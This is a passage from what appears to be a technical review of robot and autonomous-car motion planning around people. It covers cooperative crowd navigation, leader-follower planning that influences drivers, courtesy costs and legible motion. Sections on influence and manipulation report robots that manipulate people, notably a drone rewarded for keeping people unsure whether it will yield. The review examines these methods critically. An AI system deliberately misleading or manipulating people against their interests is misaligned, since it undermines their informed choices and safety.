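If the person keeps going straight, their centre and the robot's will pass only 0.4 m apart, which for most robots means a collision. The robot guards against this by replanning. As the person continues without turning, new measurements narrow the forecast of their path. If the forecast's standard deviation falls to 0.1 m, a 0.4 m sidestep by the person has a weight of only 0.0003, and in the most probable outcome the robot does nearly all of the moving. Trautman relies on replanning to deal with people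 who haven't seen the robot or don't want to help it. It works only if the evidence arrives while the robot still has time and space to turn, and supporters of the stricter view are unwilling to assume that it will.

The joint distribution usually has several peaks, because two people who meet head-on can pass on either side. The planner therefore searches by sampling. It draws possible paths for each person and for the robot separately, combines them into joint outcomes, weights each outcome by ψ and keeps the best.

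Trautman first tried the method on ten scenes from an overhead video of pedestrians at ETH Zurich. In each scene he gave the planner the same start and destination as someone walking through a crowd. A planner that ignored cooperation chose a longer path in all ten, by about 9% on average. But the people in the video had made room for another pedestrian, so the test could not show that they would have done the same for a robot.

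The interaction term is also crude. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) points out that it is the same for every pair, although different pairs of people may be flexible with each other in different ways. A nurse running to an emergency and a visitor looking for the exit would get the same ψ. In *Move Beyond Trajectories*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (including Trautman) doubt that linking individual paths captures the right features of cooperation, so they link whole distributions of paths instead.

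### The cafeteria study

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a busy student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues collected 488 runs from around 800 attempts over about three months. The robot had to travel 6 m through the area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Its top speed was 0.3 m/s, so a run took at least 20 seconds. Overhead cameras tracked everyone. The cooperative planners replanned about ten times a second, considering only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

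The diners' behaviour was unscripted, although signs at the doors warned them about the robot. In crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, they hardly noticed its first version, a low base with a camera and a laptop. The researchers then gave it roughly the shape of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. People can make room only for a robot they notice, so the results apply to fairly conspicuous robots.

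The study compared five ways of steering.

| Steering | How it worked | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | Avoided each person's most probable path, predicted independently of the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Basic cooperative | Interacting Gaussian processes, with one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative with multiple goals | The same, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |
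| Reactive | Drove straight ahead at the highest speed it rated safe | 80 | None |
| Remote control | One of six human drivers steered | 85 | None |

For the version with multiple goals, the researchers used records of where diners lingered to find likely destinations, such as the pizza counter, and how people tended to move between them. The basic cooperative planner was less than half as likely to have an unsafe run as the non-cooperative planner, even though it lacked this information and the non-cooperative planner had it. Trautman and colleagues conclude that in dense crowds, modelling cooperation matters more than predicting individuals well.

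#### What counted as unsafe

"Unsafe" meant that an operator following within a few metres had pressed an emergency stop, not that the robot had hit someone. He pressed it if the robot came within 1 m of a person or a wall and a collision seemed imminent, so the percentages measure how often he judged that a collision was coming. Some of those people might have stepped aside in the last metre, which is the behaviour in dispute, but the stop made it impossible to know. The operator was always Trautman, who had helped design the cooperative planners and presumably knew which one was running. His presence may also have changed how diners behaved around the robot.

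Walls account for an unknown share of the difference. The non-cooperative robot often tried to creep around the edge of the room, where its steering was not precise enough to keep it clear of the walls. This supports the argument about needless detours, but it makes 63% a poor estimate of the danger to people. The figure might have been lower in an open square.

The planners didn't face equally dense crowds either. Trautman and colleagues counted the stops separately for different bands of crowd density. About 46% of the non-cooperative planner's runs were in the four densest bands, compared with 19% of the multiple-goal planner's. If each cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowds as the non-cooperative planner, and kept its own rate of stops in each band, about 32% of the multiple-goal planner's runs and 42% of the basic cooperative planner's would have been unsafe. So the multiple-goal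 planner's advantage over the non-cooperative planner is closer to a factor of two than the reported factor of more than three. This estimate is approximate, since some bands contain only two or three of the multiple-goal planner's runs.

The multiple-goal planner's advantage was clearest in moderate crowds. In the lowest range of crowd density in which the operator stopped any runs, the operator stopped 5 of 19 runs with the non-cooperative planner and 2 of 30 with the multiple-goal planner. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, both planners consistently failed.

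#### The robot that only waited

The reactive planner needed no emergency stops and didn't rely on people to help it. It predicted people's movements half a second ahead, which is how long the robot took to stop from full speed, and slowed down or stopped if the risk was too high. Its journeys became disproportionately longer as the crowd got denser, and above 0.55 people per square metre it made no progress until enough diners had left.

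In the study, one planner without a model of cooperation was less safe than two planners with one. This doesn't show that a robot has to count on cooperation to be safe, because a simpler, reactive robot was safe, though slow. The reactive robot could only drive straight ahead, so a version that could steer might have got further.

In the runs it completed, the multiple-goal planner was nearly as fast as the human drivers at most densities. The conference paper describes its performance as comparable to theirs in crowds near 1 person per square metre. The later journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowers that density to 0.8, which fits better with the planner's failures in the densest crowds.

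One diner noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a way past, and kept moving to stay in front of it. This did no harm because the robot's forward speed stayed at zero, but a planner that expects people to make room has no good way to handle someone who blocks it for fun.

### Steering away from places where a robot could freeze

A robot can also try to avoid situations where it would need help. *Frozone* (2020) is a method for doing this in crowds of up to 2 people per square metre. As *COVID-Robot* (2020) explains, the robot tracks pedestrians with a depth camera and predicts where they will be. It identifies those whose speed and direction make them likely to block it, and uses their predicted positions to mark out a "potential freezing zone", where it would be most likely to get stuck and obstruct people. If the nearest of these pedestrians comes within a set distance,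 the robot turns away from the zone.

This avoids relying on people's goodwill, and a robot that stays out of the way is less of a nuisance. It works as long as the robot has somewhere else to go. In the corridor with five people abreast, the zone would stretch from wall to wall, and the robot could only wait or retreat. *Frozone* acknowledges that beyond a certain crowd density it is difficult to avoid freezing completely without human cooperation, citing Trautman and Krause's line of work.

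Another method, *DenseCAvoid* (2020), trains a neural network by trial and error to steer using predictions of where pedestrians will go. This reduced freezing by up to 48%, so at least half of the cases remained. Neither result contradicts the original argument, which concerns crowds so dense that no free path exists until somebody moves.

### Solving for the robot and the crowd together

Interacting Gaussian processes make close approaches improbable without forbidding them. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) keeps the joint planning but requires the robot to stay a minimum distance from everyone. Within that limit, the planner minimises the robot's distance from its goal and the effort of its movements. This optimisation problem contains a smaller one for each person, which predicts how that person would react to the robot's plan.

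The model of people is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a rule that engineers originally developed for swarms of robots. Each person has a preferred velocity, straight towards their goal at their usual speed. ORCA predicts that they will choose the velocity closest to it that avoids collisions over the next couple of seconds, assuming that everyone else follows the same rule. In symbols, the person's velocity v minimises

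|v − v<sub>pref</sub>|²

subject to a top speed and to one condition for each other person, the robot and each obstacle.

Suppose someone wants to walk straight ahead at 1.2 m/s, and the robot's planned course would lead to a collision unless they also move left at 0.2 m/s or more. ORCA predicts that they will keep walking forward at 1.2 m/s while drifting left at 0.2 m/s. If the planner instead considers a course far enough to one side that the person can walk straight ahead without a collision, ORCA predicts no drift. The prediction therefore depends on which plan the robot is considering.

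Solving one optimisation problem inside another is slow. Samavi and colleagues replaced each inner problem with a set of equations that its solution must satisfy (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions). This produces a single problem, which their software could solve ten times a second with up to three people. The problem grows with the square of the number of people, so they suggest modelling only the three or four most important people in a larger crowd.

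#### Results in simulation

The researchers simulated a 2 m wide corridor with a 1 m doorway that the robot and everyone else had to pass through. They compared SICNav with an otherwise identical planner that assumed people would keep their current speed and direction. The table gives results for five simulated people and the version of SICNav that had to estimate where they were going.

| Model controlling the simulated people | Planner | Average time to goal | Time steps in collision | Time steps stopped |
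|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | SICNav | 6.3 s | 1% | 2% |
| ORCA | Constant velocity | 7.5 s | 5% | 7% |
| Social forces | SICNav | 5.1 s | 2% | 1% |
| Social forces | Constant velocity | 7.3 s | 5% | 5% |

In one scene, a simulated person stood in the doorway. The SICNav robot kept moving towards the door because it predicted that the person would move, and they did. The constant-velocity robot went back and forth from one side of the person to the other and never got through.

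People controlled by ORCA react as SICNav predicts, so the first two rows overstate its performance. The social force model, which treats people as if they repel one another, is a better test because SICNav was not designed around it. But its simulated pedestrians also move to avoid others. The simulations show how much a robot can gain if people cooperate, but not how often people would do so.

ORCA is a reasonable model of real pedestrians, though not the best available. Samavi and colleagues used it to predict 4.8 seconds of movement in five sets of recordings. Its average error across the five was 56 cm, compared with 62 cm for the constant-velocity assumption and 38 cm for a leading neural network. They chose ORCA because they could build it into the planner, which is difficult with a neural network.

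#### Real people, including two who refused

The team also made 80 runs in which the paths of a 20 kg robot and one to three volunteers all crossed in the middle of a room. With two people, the SICNav robot strayed an average of 0.13 m from the shortest path, compared with 0.30 m for the constant-velocity planner. With three, the averages were 0.17 m and 0.27 m.

In tests with real people, SICNav was safer than the other planner only in the 20 runs with three volunteers. The researchers measured how long the robot's body was within 0.35 m of the centre of a person. With three people, this averaged 0.36 seconds per run for SICNav and 0.77 for the other planner. SICNav did slightly worse with one person (0.12 seconds against zero) and with two (0.38 against 0.26).

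SICNav counted on people to cooperate but still often slowed down and let a person cross first, because it predicted that everyone would adjust a little and the way would soon be clear. The constant-velocity robot swerved around the place where it predicted the person would be.

In a separate demonstration, two people walked straight at the robot without trying to avoid it. SICNav kept predicting that they would go around. Each time they came closer than predicted, it made a new plan that began by reversing, so the robot backed up for about eight seconds. When they stopped, it went around one of them and on to its goal. Samavi and colleagues argue that a wrong prediction is harmless as long as the robot can avoid a collision for one step, after which it can plan again. That is true when the floor behind the robot is empty, but if a crowd had closed in behind it, it could not have reversed,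 and Bajcsy's warning that a safe step now does not guarantee a safe plan later would apply.

Tracking is another weak point. The lab had a motion-capture system, but Trautman and colleagues had only noisy measurements of people's positions in the cafeteria. They had tried an earlier relative of ORCA there and abandoned it, as their robot sometimes failed to respond even to a single person walking directly at it.

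#### The 2025 version

*SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple guess about where people are going with a neural network that generates several joint forecasts for everyone in the scene. For example, an oncoming person might pass on the left in one forecast and on the right in another. ORCA then adjusts the forecasts so that nobody collides. The planner starts with weights based on how likely each forecast is, and updates them along the planned path according to how well each forecast fits the adjusted movements.

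The planner can thus choose whichever forecast best suits the robot's objective. This is useful when a person could go either way, because the robot's movement may determine which way they go. But it also biases the planner towards forecasts that are convenient for the robot. If passing on the left saves the robot time, the planner may favour the forecast in which the person leaves the left side free, even if the person has already decided otherwise. Interacting Gaussian processes have a similar weakness, since they also choose the robot's path and the people's paths together. Both methods rely on replanning to guard against this bias.

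The researchers tested the new version in 240 laboratory runs and over more than 8 km outdoors. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) also gives a preliminary account of nearly 7 km of autonomous driving in two hours, indoors and outdoors, in places the robot had not seen before. That is an average of almost 1 m/s, a slow walking pace and more than three times the top speed of the cafeteria robot. A robot that often froze could not have maintained that average. The distance alone does not show how dense the crowds were or how much of the avoiding pedestrians did, and researchers have had to measure people's cooperation with robots separately.

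## The view that robots should plan for their effect on people

A car waiting for a gap in heavy traffic may wait a long time, but if it edges towards the next lane, the driver there will often slow down and make a gap. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that a car's movements change what other drivers do whether or not its software takes this into account, so the software should consider those responses when choosing how the car moves. Cars that only predict other drivers and keep out of their way tend to drive too cautiously, and other people find their behaviour hard to interpret.

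Interacting Gaussian processes look for the most probable way for a robot and the people around it to pass one another. Sadigh and colleagues' planner instead looks for the movement with the best outcome for the robot, given how people would respond. That comes closer to treating people as something the robot controls, which Trautman warned against. However, the drivers in this model have their own objective and give way only when that is their best option.

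### The car leads and the driver follows

The planner looks a short time ahead. Let u<sub>R</sub> be the car's planned steering and acceleration over that time, u<sub>H</sub> the driver's, and x the present positions and speeds. For any plan the car might follow, the planner works out the driver's best response:

u<sub>H</sub>\*(u<sub>R</sub>) = the u<sub>H</sub> that maximises R<sub>H</sub>(x, u<sub>R</sub>, u<sub>H</sub>)

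It then chooses the plan that gives the car the highest reward once the driver has responded:

u<sub>R</sub>\* = the u<sub>R</sub> that maximises R<sub>R</sub>(x, u<sub>R</sub>, u<sub>H</sub>\*(u<sub>R</sub>))

R<sub>H</sub> is the driver's total reward and R<sub>R</sub> is the car's. As usual in receding-horizon planning, the car repeats this at every step.

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the driver's reward as a weighted sum of five things: staying away from the road's edges, keeping to the middle of a lane, driving near the speed limit, keeping the car pointed along the road and avoiding other cars. The researchers estimated the weights from one person's driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from behaviour.

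To improve a plan, the planner needs to know how a small change in the car's movement would alter the driver's response. At the driver's best response, the slope of R<sub>H</sub> with respect to u<sub>H</sub> is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u<sub>H</sub>\*/∂u<sub>R</sub> = −(∂²R<sub>H</sub>/∂u<sub>H</sub>²)<sup>−1</sup> × ∂²R<sub>H</sub>/∂u<sub>H</sub>∂u<sub>R</sub>

For example, suppose a driver travelling at h m/s is behind a robot car travelling at r m/s. The driver wants to go at 30 m/s but also to match the robot car's speed, so R<sub>H</sub> = −(h − 30)² − (h − r)². The driver's best response is halfway between 30 m/s and the robot car's speed, h = (30 + r) ÷ 2. The formula also gives a slope of −(−4)<sup>−1</sup> × 2 = 0.5, so the driver slows by 0.5 m/s for every 1 m/s that the robot car slows.

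Now suppose the car's designers also prefer it to travel at 30 m/s but want it to slow the driver down, and set R<sub>R</sub> = −(r − 30)² − 16h. A planner that treated the driver's speed as fixed would choose 30 m/s, and the driver would also travel at 30 m/s. The leader-follower planner chooses 26 m/s, which slows the driver to 28 m/s.

### What the simpler model leaves out

In reality, drivers also try to influence the car, and neither side knows exactly what the other is trying to achieve. Sadigh first describes this as a full two-player game, then gives several reasons for not solving it. Solving it takes too much computation even with a limited set of possible positions and actions, and there was no known method for continuous movement. The game can also have several equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, and it is unclear which one a planner should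 choose. Another reason is that people don't solve games while driving.

The leader-follower form, also called a Stackelberg game, avoids these problems by having the car commit to a plan and the driver respond to it. The modeled driver responds as if they knew the car's plan for the next few moments. Sadigh justifies this by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for a person to guess the rest of the movement from its beginning.

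Under this assumption, the human driver always understands what the car intends, so the planner gains nothing by making that intention clearer. A real driver who sees a car drift towards the lane marking may not know whether it is merging or just steering badly, and a driver looking at a phone may not see it at all. The model also leaves out drivers who speed up to discourage a merge, because it treats the driver as a follower who never tries to change the car's plan. Sadigh accepts that the model would work badly with adversarial drivers. The car can abandon a merge when the driver fails to brake, but only if it still has room.

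### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

In some tests, the researchers rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the driver and left the planner to find a manoeuvre that would cause it. When they rewarded it for slowing the driver down, the car merged in front. When they rewarded it for making the driver change lanes, it blocked two lanes so that the driver would move into the third. To get the driver to cross a junction first, it backed up slightly, although nobody had programmed reversing as a signal. The car also merged in front of drivers when its objective was only to reach its destination faster.

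Ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, then tried the system in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view of the road from above. In the control runs, the car's objective was essentially to drive fast without colliding. In the other runs, the researchers added a reward for the effect they wanted.

| Situation | Added reward | Result compared with control runs | Test statistic |
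|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, car in the next lane | Driver goes slowly | Drivers went more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Highway, car ahead in the same lane | Driver moves left, or right | Drivers moved to the rewarded side | F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Junction | Driver crosses first | More drivers crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

In all three situations, differences this large between conditions would occur less than once in 10,000 times if the added reward had no effect. This is strong evidence that the car could influence these drivers, though they didn't respond exactly as the model predicted. The study tested only one driver at a time and nobody was in danger, so people might behave differently on a real road.

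The study also measured whether drivers did what the researchers had rewarded, which is not the same as whether the drivers benefited. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a car planning in this way is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. But this efficiency is the car's, and a driver who has to brake may lose time. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that researchers who develop such planners tend to report measures of the automated car, such as its speed.

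### Charging the car for the inconvenience it causes

The better a planner predicts people's responses, the more it can use them at people's expense. If a car will save time by cutting in and the driver behind is sure to brake, an objective that covers only the car's own trip favours cutting in. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that as planners improved, robot cars were going from too cautious to too aggressive. Their solution was to add a courtesy term to the car's objective:

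car's total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's baseline cost)

The baseline is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The car's objective penalizes making the driver worse off than the baseline but does not reward making them better off. Sun and colleagues took this asymmetry from prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains.

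They tried three baselines: the robot car is absent, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on as before. To see why the choice matters, suppose a driver wants to turn right at a junction as a robot car approaches from the left. If the robot car keeps going, it loses no time and the driver waits 4 seconds. If it slows down, it loses 3 seconds and the driver doesn't wait.

| Baseline | λ | Cost of keeping going | Cost of slowing down | Car's choice |
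|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Keep going |
| Car absent | 1 | 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Slow down |
| Car carries on as before | 1 | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Keep going |

With the first baseline, the choice changes at λ = 0.75. With the last baseline, no weight is high enough to make the car slow down, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. Sun and colleagues' simulated car likewise went first under the "carries on" baseline and yielded under the other two. Designers therefore partly decide who is entitled to go first when they choose a baseline.

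In simulated merges, increasing the courtesy weight λ made the car leave a larger gap until the human driver no longer had to brake. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. With a very high λ, when an obstacle blocked the car's lane, the car reversed to hold up a third vehicle so that the driver could get past. The courtesy term covered only that driver, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to everyone is much harder.

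They also tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They fitted objectives with and without the term to 100 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. On another 53 lane changes, the objective with the term produced paths closer to the real ones. This is decent evidence that drivers consider one another, but it doesn't determine how courteous a robot should be. Sun and colleagues say that λ is difficult to set and that designers may not want a car to copy human drivers. None of these tests had real drivers interact with the courteous car.

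The hospital robot's objective has no penalty for delaying the nurse it is approaching, and a courtesy term would add one. Leader-follower planning could predict the delay, but only if the planner's model of the nurse includes the possibility that she wants to go through the door.

### Influence that wears off

Leader-follower planning normally assumes that people will respond to the same manoeuvre the same way every time. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having people meet a robot car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car's objective was to slow them down without a collision, while the participants earned points for making progress. Ten people used a driving simulator, and another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and then chose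 whether to yield or pass.

The online participants passed the car significantly more often at the end than at the start, except at the roundabout, because they had rarely yielded there to begin with. In all three simulator settings, drivers got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. They had practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so the improvement probably came from learning how the car behaved.

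This was a demanding test of influence because the participants had a good reason to stop yielding. Holding them up served no other purpose, and they lost points when the car succeeded. People might keep making room for a car that needed to merge.

Sagheb and colleagues' solution was to make the robot less predictable. Their most successful method in simulation models a person's belief about whether the robot is trying to avoid a collision, and rewards the robot for keeping the person unsure. They acknowledge that the method may mislead people.

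They tried the method on a drone that repeatedly crossed the paths of 11 people as they carried blocks across a room to build a tower. The ordinary drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. Each person met each drone 25 times, and the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing away. The evidence that influence faded was weaker here. The ordinary drone backed away more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

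In later work, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues model how people adapt (*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, 2025). The robot treats a person's strategy as hidden and changeable by its own actions. It estimates the current strategy and how that strategy is likely to develop, then plans for the person's future responses as well as the next one. The robot maintained its influence over more than 25 encounters better than with earlier methods, including in a study of 20 people driving a simulated car.

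Such a model could also help designers avoid side effects. Sagheb and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive if robot cars repeatedly merge in front of them or always yield to them.

### Acting so that people reveal their goals

A robot can also use people's responses to learn about them. Sadigh describes a car that does this by adding a reward for information to its objective:

total reward = usual reward + λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

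Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when every possibility seems equally likely. Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that a driver is attentive. If it nudges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver has a 90% chance of braking and a distracted one has a 20% chance. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the car had stayed in its lane, both kinds of driver would probably have kept going, so the car would have learned little.

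Eight people tested this in a simulator while either watching the road or playing a phone game. The robot car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into a junction. It judged their attention more accurately than a car that only watched, and tended to back off when they were distracted. Testing a driver's attention this way is most dangerous when the driver is distracted. Sadigh reports that in some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or even collided with it in the simulation, because its usual reward was inadequate.

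In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues proposed that robots guide people towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. They score a situation by comparing the predicted next actions for every pair of possible goals and adding up the differences. Four possible goals make six pairs, so if each pair scores 1 when its actions are completely different, the total ranges from 0 when every goal requires the same action to 6 when each requires a different one.

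They first applied this to cooking, where a robot and a person took turns to prepare one of 30 meals and only the person knew which. The robot favoured steps useful for many meals. For example, if the meal could be a salad or a stew, the robot would finish fetching the shared ingredients without adding any to the bowl or the pan. The person would then have to choose where to put the kale, which would reveal the meal.

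In simulation, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps if nobody made a mistake. The new method added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a method based on Sadigh's information reward and 11.0 for one that updated its guess without steering the person. The information reward did worse because it made the robot take overly specific actions too early. In one trial, for example, a physical robot using this reward fetched an onion when the meal was a kale and tomato smoothie.

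The competitive test was hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, an autonomous seeker and a hider controlled by a person. The seeker let the hider see it, so that the hider fled towards a point where the escape routes diverged. The seeker then moved out of the hider's view and watched which route the hider took. With physical robots, it caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, compared with 66 for random searching and 51 for direct pursuit.

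These results are promising, but they provide little evidence of how the public would respond. The simulated people followed strategies from a list that the robot already had, and one of the researchers played the human in all the trials with physical robots. The method also assumes that people don't change their goal partway through, as a cook might after finding that the yogurt has spoiled.

### Signalling and manipulation

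Some influence is unavoidable whenever a robot and a person share a space, and it can help both of them. Sadigh argues in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that such influence can make driving more efficient and often safer. The ethical difficulty is distinguishing helpful influence from manipulation.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, describes manipulation as influence that disregards or goes against a person's interests. It considers manipulation intentional when designers build a goal such as compliance into the system's objectives. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) says the threat to autonomy is greatest when people are unaware of the influence. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that a choice can't count as consent if technology prompted it but the person believes it was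 their own idea, which the paper calls "hidden influence".

These works are mainly about social robots, but their concerns also apply to how robots move. An ordinary signal openly gives people accurate information about what a robot will do and lets them decide how to respond. A car that backs up at a junction to let a driver go first meets this standard because it is actually giving way and the driver benefits.

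A car that merges in front of someone purely to slow them down acts openly but against their interests, so this is manipulation under the first definition, although most drivers would probably call it obstruction. If the car has to merge to reach its exit, the other driver's braking is a side effect, which a courtesy term can limit. The unpredictable drone is harder to defend, since it achieved its goal by keeping people unsure whether it would avoid them.

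Small changes in speed can be ambiguous. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* describes a simulator experiment in which 19 drivers waited to turn left across the path of an automated car that had the right of way. In some encounters, the car slowed briefly, then returned to its original speed. A driver could easily mistake the slowing for a sign that the car would wait.

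Getting people to reveal their goals raises the same issue. It leads to better help for the cook, but it also gets the hider caught. That is fair in a game the hider has agreed to play, but it would be harder to justify getting someone to reveal their destination if they had a good reason to keep it private.

A courtesy term protects people's interests only as far as the driver's modelled cost function includes them, and it doesn't prevent deception. In the basic leader-follower model, the driver always knows the car's plan and so can't be misled about it. To penalise misleading movements, a planner would also need a model of what people expect the robot to do next.

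## The view that robots should move in ways people can read

A pedestrian who can't tell which side a delivery robot will pass on may hesitate and end up in its way. Robot cars can surprise drivers similarly. Supporters of this view think many conflicts begin when people misread a robot, and that the robot can prevent them by making its plan obvious from how it moves.

Clear movement may also make it easier for a robot to plan around people. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* argues that people commit to a course sooner when a robot's movements are less ambiguous, so the robot depends less on an accurate model of their reactions. The robot still needs people to want to avoid it, but they have more time to do so.

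### Reaching for one of two cups

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legible from predictable robot movement in 2013, and Dragan and Srinivasa developed the mathematics in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014). Legible movement quickly reveals the robot's goal, while predictable movement is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. Handwriting can also be predictable or legible. Friends would expect a diary to be in its owner's usual scrawl, but they would want a letter to be easier to read.

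Both definitions use a cost function C for what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path to a goal G is simply

the path to G that minimises C

To measure legibility, the planner estimates how probable each goal seems to someone who has seen only part of the movement:

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−(cost so far + least cost from here to G − least cost from the start to G))

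P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The exponent contains the extra cost of the detour the robot would be making if G were its goal, so a goal seems less likely the more the movement leads away from it. The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability given to the true goal G\*:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | movement up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is largest at the start, when the observer most needs the information. One option is the time remaining.

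Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand of two cups that stand 20 cm apart, and its hand starts 60 cm back from them, midway between the two. The observer expects short paths, with a cost of 1 for every 2 cm travelled. The table compares the direct path with one that moves diagonally until the hand is 15 cm forward and in line with the right-hand cup, then goes straight ahead.

| Distance moved forward | Probability of the right-hand cup, direct path | Probability of the right-hand cup, bent path |
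|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 63% | 89% |
| 30 cm | 83% | 95% |
| 45 cm | 98% | 99% |

If the hand moves forward at a steady speed and these three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the direct path has a legibility of 76% and the bent path 93%. The direct path is the most efficient and the most predictable, but its first part would suit either cup almost equally well. The bent path is 2.2 cm longer.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm moving toward one of two objects. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the legible movements, although the effect was small. The dot's and the human's direct movements matched expectations better than their legible ones, but HERB's did not. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different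 answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object. A planner's C may therefore be wrong for a particular observer, which makes both calculations less reliable.

### Making tea with a robot arm

Watching a video of a robot is easier than working next to one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot called HERB. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. The third order was the important one, because the cups were close together and it was hard to tell which one the robot was reaching for.

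Each person worked with three kinds of movement. Functional movement only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and it often took a twisting path. Predictable movement was direct, and legible movement exaggerated the reach towards the correct side.

People identified the cup 33% sooner with legible than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Fifteen also completed the whole order sooner, but the difference in completion time was not significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people worked out the right cup early but then looked back at the robot to check. Legible movement may therefore shorten the team's time slightly, but the study was too small to confirm this.

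Functional movement was clearly the worst in time and in people's ratings. The comparison exaggerates its disadvantage, because the researchers chose the least legible path from a small set the functional planner had produced. They also made every movement last the same time, so the legible path took no extra time despite being longer.

People felt equally safe with legible and predictable movement. Legible movement also did not help with the first order, where the cups were far enough apart for a direct reach to be clear. In the ambiguous case, people tended to rate legible movement as closer to what they would have expected, even though it was less direct, apparently because they had come to think of the helpful movement as the natural one. When 16 other people watched videos without having to work out the robot's goal, they chose the predictable movement as the better match to their expectations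 about 70% of the time.

### When people expect the wrong plan

Some expectations concern a whole plan, such as the order in which a robot does its jobs or where it puts things down. The person may also have a mistaken idea of what the robot can do or of the state of the room. Explicable planning is a method for choosing plans that make sense to such a person. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) proposed that the robot choose the plan π that minimises

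cost(π) + α × distance(π, the plan the person expects)

The cost comes from the robot's model of its task, while the expected plan comes from the person's model of the robot. With a higher weight α, the robot will accept a higher-cost plan to better match the expected one. The robot rarely has direct access to the person's model, so *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a version that uses a model learned from labelled plans instead.

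Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, object that this sum puts no limit on how bad a plan can be by the robot's own standards. In their example, a robot hands someone a box by placing it at one of two spots on a table. The person expects the robot to use the nearer spot, which is next to a water cup. Knocking the cup over would do no harm if it were empty, but if it were full, the water could cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full.

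Suppose the robot's planner assigns a penalty of 1 to placing the box at A and 2 to placing it at B, and that placing it at A has a 2% chance of knocking over the cup. If a spill from a full cup has a penalty of 500, the risk adds 10 to the penalty for A. Let the distance from the expected plan be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let α be 10.

| Water cup | Spot | Robot's cost | Cost plus 10 × distance |
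|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | A | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | B | 2 | 12 |
| Full | A | 11 | 11 |
| Full | B | 2 | 12 |

The robot chooses A both times. A lower α would avoid the full cup here, but designers would have to find a suitable value for every situation.

Safe explicable planning replaces the sum with a limit. The robot looks for the plan that would be best in the person's model, among those that satisfy

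return in the robot's model ≥ δ × the best possible return in the robot's model

The return is the total reward the robot expects. Designers choose δ between 0 and 1. If a successful handover is worth 20, the returns with a full cup are 9 for A and 18 for B. With δ at 0.8, a plan's return must be at least 14.4, which is 0.8 times the best return, so the robot has to use B. With an empty cup, the returns are 19 for A and 18 for B, so both spots pass and the robot uses A, as the person expects.

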